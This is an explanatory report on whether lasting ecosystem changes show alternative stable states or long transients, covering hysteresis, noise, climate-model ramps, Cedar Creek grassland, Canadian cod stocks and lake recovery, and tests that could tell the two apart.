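Two neighbouring fields with the same soil and climate can contain different plants because different seeds reached them first. Ecologists often take such differences as evidence of alternative stable states. Fukami and Nakajima (2011), in *Community assembly*, used a simulation to ask whether the differences might instead be temporary.

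Each simulated patch had 2,000 cells, each with room for one plant, and a pool of 30 species. Every year, each species had a 5 per cent chance of 20 new seeds arriving from outside, and established plants produced seeds of their own. A plant kept its cell until it died. An empty cell went to the species best suited to its conditions among those whose seeds had arrived. The researchers simulated ten communities for 1,600 years with the same species pool and the same cells, so the communities differed only through chance, mainly in when each species arrived.

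In some runs, a species also competed better next to its own kind, as can happen when plants change the soil in their favour. This feedback produced differences that lasted to the end of those runs. Without it, the communities approached a single stable state, though this could take a long time.

When 10 per cent of plants died each year instead of 50 per cent, cells became free less often, so better-suited species took longer to replace the early arrivals. Runs that differed only in their death rate had different amounts of variation between communities until about year 150, but ended with the same amount. Communities also diverged more at the start and took longer to converge when the cells were similar to one another.

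Fukami and Nakajima compared the communities at year 60 with those at year 1,600. Sixty years is a long time in this model, because a species can fill the space available to it in three. With a 10 per cent death rate, fewer than 0.2 per cent of the original plants would still be alive at year 60. Yet in one comparison, an ecologist surveying the communities that year could wrongly conclude that history matters more where feedback is weaker. The communities with weaker feedback differed more from each other until about year 70, because their death rate was lower and their cells more uniform, but in the end the communities with stronger feedback differed more.

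Temporary differences of this kind have some experimental support. Fukami and Nakajima cite a laboratory experiment in which microbial communities differed according to the order in which species arrived. The differences lasted for 20 to 40 generations after the last species was added, depending on ecosystem size, and then the communities converged.

They also found a reversal in a much simpler model of animals grazing on vegetation, where plots with one stable state differed more for a while than plots with two. The model's equation has the same form as the budworm equation, with plants in place of budworms and grazers in place of birds. It has two stable amounts of vegetation at a grazing rate of 1.63, but only one at 1.60. The researchers ran 50 simulations at each rate, starting with different amounts of vegetation. At 1.60, the ghost of the overgrazed state held back plots that started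 with very little vegetation, while the others recovered quickly. The plots therefore differed widely between about time 10 and time 40, then became alike by about time 90. At 1.63, the plots moved apart more slowly.

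## Can hysteresis appear in a system with only one stable state?

Yes, hysteresis can appear if the driver changes too fast for the system to keep up. Hysteresis shows up on a plot of state against driver as a loop between the path taken as the driver rises and the path taken as it falls. A system with one stable state also traces a loop if it lags behind the driver. This apparent hysteresis disappears if the driver changes slowly enough, or if the driver stops and the observer waits.

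### A loop without any feedback

The simplest example is

dx/dt = −k(x − a)

where x is the state, a is the driver and k is the rate at which the system closes the gap between them. For any fixed a, the only equilibrium is x = a, and it is stable.

If the driver a rises steadily by r per year, the state falls behind, and the further behind it is, the faster it moves. Once it is r/k behind, it moves at the same speed as the driver and the lag stops growing. When the driver comes back down at the same speed, the state settles at r/k above it. The rising and falling paths are therefore 2r/k apart at any value of the driver.

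If k is 0.1 per year, the relaxation time is 10 years. Suppose the driver rises from 0 to 1 over 100 years and returns over another 100. Then r is 0.01 per year and the gap is 0.2, a fifth of the range. If the driver takes 1,000 years in each direction, the gap is 0.02.

In the 100-year case, the state keeps rising for about seven years after the driver reverses, because it is still below the driver. Someone who saw only those years might think the change had become self-sustaining. When the driver returns to 0, the state is still at 0.1, but if the driver then stays at 0, the state falls to 0.01 within 23 years. A bistable system could stay on the upper path permanently.

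The gap shrinks to a tenth of the range when the driver takes 20 relaxation times to rise and another 20 to fall. For a lake with a relaxation time of 60 years, pollution would have to rise over 1,200 years and fall over another 1,200. A driver that changes within a decade or two, as AI use may, will produce a hysteresis loop in almost any system that takes decades to respond.

Very fast ramps also produce small loops, because the system hardly has time to respond. In the same example, the widest gap is about 0.45 if the driver takes 10 years to change in each direction but only 0.09 if it takes one year. Comparing two ramps is therefore informative only if both are slow relative to the system's response.

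### What remains when the ramp slows down

A bistable system keeps a loop at any speed. Berglund and Gentz (2001), in *The effect of additive noise on dynamical hysteresis*, study the equation

dx/dt = x − x³ + a

which has two stable states when a is between −0.385 and 0.385. As in Kuiper's lake model, the state jumps at one end of this range on the way up and at the other on the way back, so even an infinitely slow ramp leaves a loop 0.77 wide, measured along the driver's axis. The table compares this with the linear system, using widths calculated from the two equations.

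| Change in the driver per year | Loop width, one stable state (k = 0.1) | Loop width, two stable states |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.94 |
| 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.81 |
| 0.0001 | 0.002 | 0.78 |
| Infinitely slow | 0 | 0.77 |

The excess over 0.77 shrinks roughly as r^(2/3), so a ramp 1,000 times slower makes it about 100 times smaller. This exponent follows from the time the system needs to pass the ghost. When the driver is a distance μ past the bifurcation, that time is about 1/√μ, ignoring constants. The driver moves at rate r, so after a time t it is rt past the bifurcation. The system escapes roughly when the elapsed time equals the time needed, or t = 1/√(rt). This gives t = r^(−1/3), at which point the driver is rt = r^(2/3) past the bifurcation.

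Physicists first derived this law for a model of a bistable laser. Berglund and Gentz prove it for a system with one variable, no noise and a driver that moves slowly back and forth past both bifurcations. If the driver turns back before it reaches either bifurcation, the system stays in one well. As the driver slows, the loop then shrinks to zero in proportion to the driver's speed, as in the linear system. A vanishing loop therefore doesn't rule out a second stable state. In Kuiper's model, slowly raising the phosphorus load of a clear lake from 1 to 3 milligrams and lowering it again would leave no loop, although the lake is bistable over most of that range.

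Noise also changes how the loop area depends on the sweep rate, r. Berglund and Gentz show that strong enough noise pushes the system across the unstable threshold before the bifurcation, which makes the loop slightly smaller than the one an infinitely slow ramp would leave without noise. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Universal scaling laws for dynamical-thermal hysteresis*, measured loops in five magnetic alloys and simulated several other systems. The excess area grew as r^(2/3) for fast sweeps but as r^(1/3) for slow ones, where thermal fluctuations had time to move the material from one state to the other. They could not sweep the alloys slowly enough to measure the loop's limiting size, so they extrapolated it. *Dynamic hysteresis at a noisy saddle-node shows power-law scaling but nonuniversal exponent* (2023) reports an exponent of 0.66 for the loop area without noise, but no universal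 exponent with noise.

### Thirty jars of microbes

Garnier, Hulot and Petchey (2020), in *Manipulating the strength of organism–environment feedback increases nonlinearity and apparent hysteresis*, studied how feedback affects the hysteresis loop, first in a model and then in an experiment. The model is the lake equation in continuous time, where the exponent p sets how sharply recycling rises. They treated p as the strength of the feedback and varied it from 0 to 10. For each value, they raised the inflow from 0 to 1 and lowered it again, once over 200 time steps and once over 20,000. They measured hysteresis as the average difference between the outward and return paths.

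The model is bistable only when p is above about 4. Below that, the slow ramp produced no measurable hysteresis, but the fast ramp did, and the amount increased with p. Above 4, both ramps produced hysteresis, and the fast ramp produced more. Finding hysteresis with the fast ramp alone would therefore not show that the model is bistable.

Feedback can widen the loop before a second stable state exists because recycling offsets part of the loss, which slows recovery. The lag is roughly r/k, so halving the recovery rate k doubles the lag. Where the feedback is strongest, the model's equation gives a recovery rate of about 0.35 per time step for p = 2 and 0.16 for p = 3.

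The team filled 30 glass jars with two species of bacteria, two single-celled species that eat bacteria and a single-celled predator that eats those. They warmed the jars from 15 to 25°C over 30 days, kept them at 25°C for a week and cooled them back to 15°C over another 30 days. Every two days they measured the oxygen in the water and counted the organisms.

Five groups of six jars received different amounts of air. One group was open to the air, three groups received 200, 100 or 50 millilitres of air every second day, and the last stayed almost completely closed. Fresh oxygen soon replaces what the organisms use in an open jar but not in a closed one, so organisms in a closed jar have a stronger effect on the oxygen they depend on.

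Jars with less air exchange tended to show more hysteresis in total biomass, although the difference was only just significant in the simplest analysis. For oxygen, jars within the same treatment varied so much that the difference between treatments was not significant. The closed jars varied most, and five of the six ended up in a low-oxygen group that included none of the open jars.

Garnier and colleagues call this hysteresis apparent because the jars changed gradually, as in the model with p below 4, and none jumped abruptly from one state to another. They suspect the communities were still in a transient state, perhaps because the temperature changed too quickly for them to respond fully.

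The explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it, because all the jars went through the same temperature changes at the same speed. In the simulations, comparing a fast ramp with a slow one distinguished apparent hysteresis from real hysteresis. In the jars, a ramp ten times slower would have taken nearly two years. Varying the ramp speed is only one of several possible tests, though. Keeping the jars at 15°C for a few more months at the end would have been quicker, and the researchers suggest a longer experiment.

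Some of the gap may be due to the passage of time rather than temperature. The water started with about 10 per cent oxygen, and this rose in every jar during the warming phase as oxygen diffused in from the air, so the warming phase began far from equilibrium. The experiment had no jars kept at 15°C throughout, which would have shown how much the oxygen and the community changed with time alone.

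A jar could also show little hysteresis in oxygen without having recovered. In the jars with small oxygen loops, the predators and their prey appeared to have effectively died out, so there was little left to use the oxygen. A species that dies out in an isolated jar can't come back, so the jars with the smallest loops may have had the most permanent losses.

### Raising and lowering carbon dioxide

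Climate modellers can repeat a ramp of the driver at different speeds, and can hold the driver constant while the model runs on for centuries. They often use "hysteresis" for any lag. *Reversibility in an Earth System model in response to CO2 concentration changes*, for example, applies the word to quantities that lag global temperature.

Smith, Bilge and colleagues (2026), in *Response of ice sheets, sea-ice and sea level in climate stabilisation*, define hysteresis loosely because, they argue, the real Earth never reaches equilibrium. They warmed a model planet by about 2°C per century, stopped emissions for 50 years and then removed carbon dioxide from the air. Arctic sea ice appeared to return as the planet cooled. Antarctic sea ice kept shrinking after emissions stopped and did not simply grow back during the cooling. The Antarctic result counts as hysteresis under their definition,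 but it is weak evidence for a second stable state because the far south was still slowly warming after emissions stopped.

Longer runs at fixed carbon dioxide can show whether apparent hysteresis reflects bistability. Li (2013) used a detailed climate model to test whether sea ice has true hysteresis. When carbon dioxide rose and fell very gradually, the model seemed to have two different amounts of winter ice at the same concentration. Hankel and Tziperman (2022) report in *An approach for projecting the timing of abrupt winter Arctic sea ice* that Li then continued the model at two of these concentrations. At each one, the ice settled at the same amount whether carbon dioxide had been rising or falling, so there was no bistability at either concentration. The two amounts had differed because even the very gradual ramp was too fast for the ice to keep up.

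Such long runs take a lot of computing time, so Hankel and Tziperman looked for a faster method. They changed how much sunlight the surface reflects in a simple model of Arctic sea ice to create one version with a wide range of bistability, one with a narrow range and one with none. All three traced loops when carbon dioxide rose and fell, and the loops from fast ramps looked much alike. As the ramps slowed, the loop closed only in the version without bistability. They therefore propose running several ramps at different speeds, recording the concentrations at which the ice disappears and returns, and extrapolating both to an infinitely slow ramp. If the two extrapolated concentrations are equal, the model has no bistability.

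This extrapolation is difficult for a system that is almost bistable. Hankel and Tziperman also use the equation dx/dt = −x³ + a, which has one stable state but is on the edge of having two. Balancing the terms as for the two-thirds law gives a loop width that shrinks as r^(3/5), so a ramp ten times slower makes the loop only about four times narrower. The excess width of a bistable loop shrinks at nearly the same rate. Distinguishing the two cases therefore depends on whether the total width is approaching zero, which is hard to establish from a few fast ramps.

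Holding conditions fixed can also show that a system really is bistable. Cini, Zappa and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-shaped hysteresis cycles of the AMOC under increasing CO2 forcing*, studied the Atlantic overturning circulation, which carries warm surface water north and cold deep water south. In three runs of a simplified climate model, started from nearly identical states, they raised carbon dioxide from 354 to 954 parts per million over 3,000 years and lowered it again over another 3,000. The circulation collapsed as carbon dioxide rose and recovered as it fell in every run, but the concentration at collapse differed between runs by up to 150 parts per million, and the concentration at recovery by up to 300.

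In one run, the circulation collapsed between 650 and 700 parts per million and recovered at about 750, so the hysteresis loop was reversed. A simple lag can't produce this because it always delays recovery to a lower concentration. Cini and colleagues attribute the reversal to the model's irregular fluctuations, which can move the circulation between two stable states before the driver forces it to switch.

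To check, they restarted one of the runs at four points before its collapse, with five slightly different starts at each point, and held carbon dioxide fixed. At 714 parts per million, all five runs collapsed. At lower concentrations, some runs collapsed while others from almost the same starting point did not. Bistability is the better explanation for this divergence because the team had already found both a strong and a collapsed circulation at 354 parts per million in the same model. Divergence alone would be weaker evidence, since it can be temporary, as it was in Fukami and Nakajima's plant communities.

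Even so, all three of the original runs recovered before carbon dioxide was back at 354. With fluctuations this strong, a bistable system can leave either state by chance, so a return after a long wait doesn't prove that the system had only one stable state.

Other models give different results for the same circulation. In *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility of future Atlantic* (2025), the weakening reversed when carbon dioxide came back down, with or without extra meltwater from Greenland. The circulation recovered faster in the run with meltwater. This suggests that both runs were heading for the same equilibrium, but comparing recovery rates is weaker evidence than a run that reaches it.

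A lag can also make a system look stable when it is already heading for collapse. Cini and colleagues raised carbon dioxide in their model 10 to 60 times faster than before for 125 years, then held it fixed. Even above 1,000 parts per million, the circulation did not collapse until the concentration had been fixed for 100 to 120 years. In one set of 50 runs, they held it at 604 parts per million for 275 years, and almost half the runs ended in collapse. Someone who stopped these runs at the end of the ramp would have concluded that the circulation had survived.

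## Which ecosystems looked permanently changed, and what happened later?

Climate modellers can run a simulation until it settles, but ecologists have to wait, and few have records long enough to learn much from. Four of the better cases are a grassland in Minnesota, two fishing grounds off eastern Canada, and a group of lakes in Europe and the United States. In each, people removed most of the obvious cause of the damage, but the ecosystem stayed changed for years or decades.

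### European grasses at Cedar Creek

The grassland, in the Cedar Creek reserve, is a field that farmers abandoned in 1934. In 1982, ecologists began adding nitrogen and other nutrients to small plots there, at eight rates from 0 to 270 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare per year. After 1991 they stopped fertilising half of the plots, chosen at random. *Low biodiversity state persists two decades after cessation of nutrient enrichment* (Isbell, Tilman and colleagues, 2013) describes the next 20 years.

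Plant diversity returned to the level of the unfertilised plots where the team had added 20 to 54 kilograms, but not where it had added 95 or more. In those plots, diversity was still far below that level in 2011, even though nitrate in the soil had dropped soon after fertilising stopped. Quackgrass, a European species, had taken over many of them, and another European grass later spread alongside it.

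Isbell and colleagues give several reasons to think the species-poor state is stable. Plots tended to be either full of quackgrass or almost free of it. Plots on the edge of the experiment, next to the species-rich vegetation surrounding it, had no more species than plots in the middle, so a shortage of seed did not seem to be the problem. Quackgrass could take over a plot or nearly vanish from it within about a year, so the plants themselves are not slow to change.

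The speed of these changes is good evidence against a simple lag, but weaker evidence against a crawl-by, the slow passage near a saddle that Francis and colleagues offer as the alternative. A system in a crawl-by can also change little for decades and then switch quickly. Isbell's team found no significant difference in 2011 between plots that had received high rates of nitrogen for 10 years and plots that had received them for 30. But with only nine plots in each group, a modest recovery would be hard to detect. The team accepts that diversity may be recovering very slowly, for instance if the added nitrogen is still leaving the litter and soil.

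The European grasses compete badly on this soil without fertiliser. When ecologists sowed them with a native grass on unfertilised ground nearby, the native displaced them within five years. Something must therefore be protecting the European grasses, most likely litter, the dead leaves that pile up when nobody burns or mows a field. Litter shades the ground and hinders native seedlings.

In *Nitrogen-Induced Hysteresis in Grassland Biodiversity*, Meyer, Broda and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in a model that tracks native plants, European grasses, the litter of each and the nitrogen in the soil. They raised the nitrogen input tenfold for 150 years and then lowered it. The soil soon recovered, but the European grasses stayed dominant.

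The model is bistable only if the effect of litter depends on which plants shed it. In the team's settings, litter from the European grasses holds back native plants twice as strongly as it holds back the European grasses. Meyer and colleagues suggest litter-exchange experiments to test whether this difference exists at Cedar Creek.

A much smaller difference would be enough. With the same settings and no seeds from outside, the state dominated by European grasses is stable if the ratio is above about 1.13. At a ratio of 1.1 that state is a saddle, but scarce native plants increase by only about 7 per cent a year and would need about 60 years to increase a hundredfold. Twenty years of observation could hardly distinguish this saddle from a stable state.

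### A clue from Park Grass

In the Park Grass experiment in England, researchers fertilised meadow plots for over a century, then stopped fertilising some of them in 1989. The number of species on those plots rose considerably within a decade. Workers mow the plots twice a year and remove the hay, so little litter builds up, whereas nobody mowed or burned the plots at Cedar Creek.

This supports the idea that litter delays recovery, but it doesn't show whether litter at Cedar Creek prevents recovery permanently or only slows it. Mowing would help in either case, by removing the feedback that keeps a bistable plot stuck or by speeding up recovery in a slow one. The comparison is also less reliable because the two sites have different plants and because the amount of nitrogen falling from the air in England began to decrease at about the time the fertiliser stopped.

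Some Park Grass plots did not recover. *An African grassland responds similarly to long-term fertilization*, which compares the English plots with a South African experiment, reports that species numbers stayed low where fertiliser such as ammonium sulphate had made the soil extremely acid. The soil in those plots was still acid after the fertiliser had gone, so part of the cause remained, and neither bistability nor slow growth is needed to explain the low species numbers.

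In 2004 and 2005, ecologists also tried to speed up recovery at Cedar Creek by raking litter off some previously fertilised ground and sowing seeds on some of it. Both measures raised diversity at first. In *One-time seed addition promotes long-term recovery of plant diversity and productivity*, Portales-Reyes, Ebel and colleagues found that only the sowing still had an effect 13 years after the treatments. Sowing had also reduced the two invasive grasses.

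This suggests that a shortage of native seed explains part of the delay, even though species-rich vegetation grows nearby. Litter could still contribute, because it can build up again after a single raking. The result also doesn't show whether the plots are bistable or just recovering slowly. A single sowing could have had a lasting effect either by pushing a bistable plot across its unstable threshold or by moving a slow plot further along in its recovery.

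The latest survey, *Prolonged Nutrient Enrichment Slows the Recovery of Biodiversity and Productivity*, extends the record to 2023 and compares plots that received nutrients for 10, 32 or all 42 years of the experiment. Its title suggests slow recovery more than permanent change. But average recovery can be slow either because every plot is improving a little or because a few plots have switched to the recovered state while the rest remain stuck. Only the histories of individual plots can distinguish these two cases.

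Another study of the site found that the mix of plants recovered after fertilising ended, while the soil kept its extra carbon for at least three decades, according to a summary in the University of Minnesota's *Retired croplands offer hope for carbon storage*. This general recovery may not have included the most heavily fertilised plots. Any recovery can also take a very long time. Isbell and colleagues cite a mountain grassland in the Czech Republic where the mix of species had stayed the same for more than 60 years after people stopped fertilising it.

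### Cod and small fish on the Scotian Shelf

Overfishing had depleted cod and other large bottom-dwelling fish on the Scotian Shelf, off Nova Scotia, by the early 1990s, when the government imposed strict fishing limits. Forage fish, the small species that larger fish eat, and bottom-living invertebrates such as crabs came to dominate. The large fish stayed scarce for years, so it would have been reasonable to call the change permanent.

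In 2011, Frank and colleagues reported that the eastern part of the shelf was returning towards its earlier state. In their account, the forage fish multiplied until they ran short of plankton, then declined, and the large fish then began to increase. Hastings and colleagues list the case in their table of long transients, at about 20 years, or 5 to 8 generations of the large fish.

Forage fish can hold back cod by eating their eggs and larvae or by competing with their young for food. A strong enough effect creates a second stable state, while a weaker one only delays recovery. The fishing limits had been in place all along, so a return without new intervention favours the explanation that recovery was only delayed. But the evidence for a return was only a few years of improvement, and fish populations can rise for that long and then fall again.

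Later data from the western part of the shelf are much less encouraging. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *4X5Y Atlantic Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment in 2024* (2026) puts the weight of spawning cod there at 2,666 tonnes in 2025, which is 24 per cent of the limit below which managers consider the stock critically depleted. Because this stock is separate from the eastern one, its low numbers can't refute Frank's finding, but they are a strong reason not to describe the whole shelf as recovered.

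### Northern cod

The cod off Newfoundland and southern Labrador once supported one of the world's largest fisheries, with a peak catch of 810,000 tonnes in 1968. The stock collapsed in the early 1990s. Canada declared a moratorium in 1992, though limited inshore fishing continued in most years. Cod deaths from fishing fell again when the government closed an inshore fishery in 2003. Since 2004, fishing has killed less than about 5 per cent of the older cod each year.

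Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026) reports that the weight of spawning cod was lowest in 1995, rose mainly between 2010 and 2016, and then stayed flat until 2024. It has since risen to an estimated 542,000 tonnes, with a 95 per cent range of 423,000 to 696,000. The commercial fishery reopened in 2024, and the reported catch in 2025 was 28,245 tonnes.

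In the assessment, the stock is at 2.3 times its limit and has a 70 per cent chance of being in the "healthy zone". This sounds better than it is because the limit is only 40 per cent of the spawning weight at which the stock would yield the largest sustainable catch, and the healthy zone begins at 80 per cent of that weight. Both thresholds have fallen in recent years because scientists revised the estimates behind them. A revised limit and a new assessment method also moved the stock out of the critical zone and allowed the fishery to reopen.

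The latest model, which uses the same method for every year, estimates that spawning northern cod increased from 284,000 tonnes in 2022 to 542,000 in 2026, and the 95 per cent ranges for those two years don't overlap. The campaign group Oceana Canada objects in *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn't Mean Recovery* that the stock's label has changed much more than the number of fish. It is right about the label, and Fisheries and Oceans Canada gives a similar warning, but the estimated increase in fish is also large.

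Changes to the limit don't explain this latest rise either. The *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2025* (2025) put the stock at 2.0 times the limit in 2025, and the newer assessment puts it at 1.9 times for the same year. The data are a better reason for doubt, because the scientists left out tagging results since 2020 that conflicted with the surveys and catches, and the 2025 survey was incomplete. The stock has probably grown a lot since 2022, but its exact size is uncertain.

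### Why the cod took so long

Slow growth can't explain most of the delay. From 2022 to 2026 the spawning stock grew by about 17 per cent a year, and at that rate a tenfold increase takes only about 14 years. The stock also stayed flat for eight years in the middle of its recovery, when a population limited only by slow growth would have kept growing.

Natural deaths are a more promising explanation. In the early 1990s the natural death rate rose so high that more than 90 per cent of the older cod would die in a year. The rate has averaged about 37 per cent a year since 1995, but it was only about 23 per cent in 2025. Fisheries and Oceans Canada attributes most of the natural deaths since 2010 to a shortage of capelin, a small fish that cod eat. Capelin collapsed in 1991 and never returned to their earlier numbers, but in 2024 and 2025 they were close to their highest level since the collapse.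 The water has also been in a warm phase since about 2020, which favours cod.

On this account, northern cod were short of food and began to increase when the food improved. The fishing moratorium removed one cause of the collapse but not the food shortage. Canadian managers partly accept this. A separate assessment by Fisheries and Oceans Canada (2026) sets the limit for capelin at the amount needed to keep northern cod at their own limit, assuming no cod fishing.

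The evidence for capelin is not fully independent, because the cod model uses capelin numbers to help estimate natural deaths. The scientists also say they don't fully understand what causes the large changes in these deaths.

Predation could also have kept the stock low. If predators eat roughly the same number of young cod each year, they take a larger share when cod are scarce, which can create a stable low state. The assessment estimates that predatory fish, including other cod, eat about as much cod as before the collapse, even though there are fewer of these predators. This is consistent with a stable low state caused by predation, although the assessment interprets it as a sign that the predators have little else to eat.

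The recent growth of the northern cod stock shows that it is no longer in a trap, if it ever was. There may still have been a trap earlier, because better food might have removed it. The evidence against a second stable state would have been much stronger if the stock had grown while capelin and temperature stayed the same.

Two nearby cod stocks have not recovered. Fisheries and Oceans Canada (2026) reports that cod in the northern Gulf of St. Lawrence have been in the critical zone since 1990 and were at 30 per cent of their limit in 2025. The stock off southern Newfoundland has been in the critical zone since 2000, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada. Because cod can recover in one place and stay depleted in another, local conditions are more likely than the biology of cod to explain the differences. Before calling either stock stuck, one would have to show that fishing, food and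 temperature there now allow a recovery.

### Lakes that cleared after 5 to 30 years

In a review by Fastner and colleagues, eight lakes all responded to phosphorus cuts within 5 to 30 years. Großer Müggelsee took more than 20 years, which is within that range.

Something slower than the algae must have made these lakes slow to change, most likely phosphorus in the mud. Hastings and colleagues give 80 to 100 generations of algae per year in German lakes, so a delay of 5 to 30 years would span roughly 400 to 3,000 generations. Other candidates that Francis and colleagues list are slow water exchange and changes in which species live in the lake.

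All eight lakes recovered, but a substantial share of such lakes could still fail to. If about 31 per cent of all such lakes failed to recover, a random sample of eight would still contain no failures 5 per cent of the time. These eight probably weren't a random sample, since people are more likely to write up a lake that cleared.

Recovery also doesn't show that a lake was never bistable, because a large enough cut in phosphorus clears a bistable lake too. The recoveries in the review show that the lakes' murky states could not last at the new, lower phosphorus loads. This is what managers most need to know, but it doesn't settle the dispute over alternative stable states.

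### How long other ecosystems have taken

Hastings and colleagues collected examples of long transients from many kinds of ecosystem. The table gives a selection.

| System | What people observed | Years | Generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microbes in the laboratory | Slow switch between states | 0.1–0.2 | 20–40 |
| Water plants in Dutch lakes | Plants gave way to murky water | 1–5 | 1–5 |
| Grasses on abandoned Dutch fields | Many different temporary communities | 9 | 10 |
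| Caribbean coral reefs | Seaweed replaced coral | 10 | 20–25 (corals), 50–100 (algae) |
| Large fish on the Scotian Shelf | Return after forage fish had dominated | 20 | 5–8 |
| Voles, lemmings and grouse in Europe | Population cycles stopped or changed length | about 30 | 60 (voles), 20–30 (lemmings), 5 (grouse) |
| Stream animals in North Carolina | Past habitat still affected diversity after restoration | 40 | 10–20 (fish), 40 (invertebrates) |
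| Dungeness crab | Large swings that later died down | 45 | 10–15 |

The microbe and crab transients differ in length by a factor of several hundred when measured in years, but by only about two or three when measured in generations. A twenty-year record is therefore long for microbes but short for cod. A table of transients like this one can't show how common permanent change is, because transients by definition end.

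Counting generations can also mislead, because the monitored organism may not be the slowest part of the system. The lakes had phosphorus in their mud, northern cod were short of capelin, and Cedar Creek had litter and perhaps too little native seed. On the Scotian Shelf, the forage fish had to decline before the large fish could return. Anyone who looked only at fertiliser, sewage or fishing would have thought that the cause was gone.

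The lakes in Fastner's review are the clearest examples of slow recovery. A continuing food shortage seems to explain the northern cod better than bistability or slow recovery alone, although a predator trap may have contributed. A longer record of eastern cod is needed before the Scotian Shelf can be called recovered. Bistability remains most plausible in the heavily fertilised plots at Cedar Creek, where soil nitrate fell quickly but the native plants still hadn't returned after 20 years.

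## What observations can separate a long transient from a second stable state?

Twenty years after the fertiliser stopped, the species-poor plots at Cedar Creek could still be either in a second stable state or recovering slowly. More years of monitoring might eventually show which, but some experiments could do so sooner. These experiments all rely on the idea that a stable state lasts while a transient ends by itself. But no state of a real ecosystem lasts forever, because a bad enough run of storms, droughts and diseases will eventually push the ecosystem out of any basin of attraction.

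### How long a stable state survives noise

Random disturbances, or noise, shake the ball in its well until it happens to climb over the peak. If ΔV is the height of the peak above the bottom of the well, and σ² is the variance that the noise adds per unit of time, the average wait is roughly

T ≈ C × exp(2ΔV/σ²)

where C depends on the shapes of the well and the peak. Physicists call this the Kramers escape time, and Abbott and Dakos (2020), in *Mapping the distinct origins of bimodality in a classic model*, use a version of it for two competing species. The wait is extremely sensitive to noise. With ΔV = 1, halving σ² from 0.5 to 0.25 raises the exponential factor from about 55 to about 2,981.

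The potential for dx/dt = 4x − 4x³ has wells at −1 and 1 with a peak of height 1 between them, and C is about 1.1. If the time unit is a year, the noisier system switches wells about once every 60 years and the less noisy one about once every 3,300 years.

Noise affects the time a system takes to pass a ghost much less than the time it takes to escape a stable state. For dx/dt = μ + x², halving the variance lengthens the average passage by at most about 26 per cent. In simulations by Koch and colleagues, the passage time halved only when the noise amplitude σ reached about 0.1. Near a saddle, the time fell steadily as noise increased, but only with the logarithm of σ, so halving the variance adds about 0.35/λ to the delay, where λ is the escape rate.

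The objection is therefore correct, but the duration of a stable state still depends on noise differently from the duration of a transient. Strict hysteresis, which remains however long one waits, exists only in a system without noise. For real ecosystems, Hastings, Abbott and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of stochasticity on the length and behaviour of ecological transients*, suggest asking whether noise can cause a switch on a realistic time scale. By that standard, a state that lasts 3,300 years is permanent for any manager, while one that lasts 60 years may not be, even though it is just as stable mathematically.

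### Noise can shorten a transient or prolong it

Hastings and colleagues simulated a population with two stable sizes, one near zero and one near its maximum. With weak noise, the population stayed near the size where it started. With moderate noise, it spent long periods at one size and then switched quickly to the other, although the driver never changed. A record of one such switch would look like the end of a long transient. With strong noise, the population fluctuated so much that it had no plateaus.

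Noise usually shortens a crawl-by because it knocks the system off the narrow path that leads close to the saddle. It can also shorten simpler transients. If nearly all the salmon in a river breed at age two, a good year for young fish produces another two years later, and this alternation can continue for many years. Random variation in the age at breeding mixes the generations and ends the alternation sooner.

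In other systems, noise keeps a transient going. Predator and prey numbers may swing in cycles that would slowly fade in constant conditions, but repeated disturbances renew the swings before they disappear. Hastings and colleagues cite an analysis that explains the large fluctuations in Dungeness crab numbers this way.

Disturbances that always push in the same direction can hold a system in almost any state. A fish stock harvested every year may settle well below its natural size, but it will leave that level when the harvest ends. Regular mowing, harvesting or stocking should therefore count as part of the driver in any test for a second stable state.

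### Watching for longer

The simplest test is to hold the driver steady and keep observing the system. Suppose a damaged lake has closed less than 10 per cent of the gap to its clear state after 20 years. If it is recovering at a rate proportional to the gap, its relaxation time must be more than about 190 years. The lake may still be recovering slowly rather than sitting in a second stable state, but clearing it this century would require intervention in either case.

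The length of the record should depend on the organism. Francis and colleagues give the example of marine reserves, where managers may judge success within a few years even though late-maturing fish need decades to reach their new population size and age structure.

The record should also cover the environment's normal variation. Mushet, McKenna and McLean (2019), in *Alternative stable states in inherently unstable systems*, describe wetlands on the North American prairies that change from dry ground to open water and back as wet and dry periods alternate, sometimes over decades. Someone who watched only during a wet period could mistake open water for a stable state. Mushet and colleagues argue that the whole cycle is the stable state, so a record must span at least one full cycle before it can show a shift to another stable state.

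Waiting can't rule out a ghost or a crawl-by, since either can produce a plateau of almost any length. Looking for a trend is more useful, because under a constant driver a system in a stable state fluctuates around a fixed average, while a system in transition drifts in one direction.

With yearly readings and independent noise, doubling the length of a record makes the estimated slope of a trend about 2.8 times as precise. Watching eight similar lakes for 10 years gives the same precision as watching one lake for 20. For the imaginary lake with a relaxation time of 60 years, detecting the recovery would take about 30 years of readings from one lake, or 10 years of readings from each of about 19 similar lakes.

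A gradual change in a driver can also cause drift. For example, the recent increase in northern cod may reflect their improved food supply. A run of good or bad years can also look like a trend. The absence of a trend is weak evidence for a stable state near a ghost attractor, because drift is slowest there.

### Looking for a feedback

Before running an experiment, one can check whether anything could hold the system in a second state. Paige, Patterson and Hastings (2026), in *Towards a unified framework for multiple stable states in ecological systems*, explain a theorem that René Thomas conjectured and Christophe Soulé proved in 2003. Apart from degenerate cases, a model made of ordinary differential equations can have two or more equilibria only if it contains a positive feedback loop, a chain of effects that leads back to where it began and amplifies the original change. The effects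 can be harmful. For example, two competitors form a positive feedback loop because each reduces the harm it suffers by harming the other.

If ecologists can rule out every such loop, they can rule out bistability, at least in the model. But finding one does not show that the system is bistable. In Meyer and colleagues' model of Cedar Creek, for example, the litter feedback can either trap the grassland or only delay its recovery, depending on how strong the feedback is.

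### Pushing the system to both sides of the threshold

The most direct test is to start several copies of a system in different states under the same conditions. Paige and colleagues describe the ideal version, in which the experimenter holds every environmental variable constant and the copies settle in different states and stay there. If all the copies recover, the healthy state is the only stable one and the system was just slow to recover. If they all return to the damaged state, either no push moved a copy across the threshold or the cause of the damage is still present, as it seems to be at Lake Christina.

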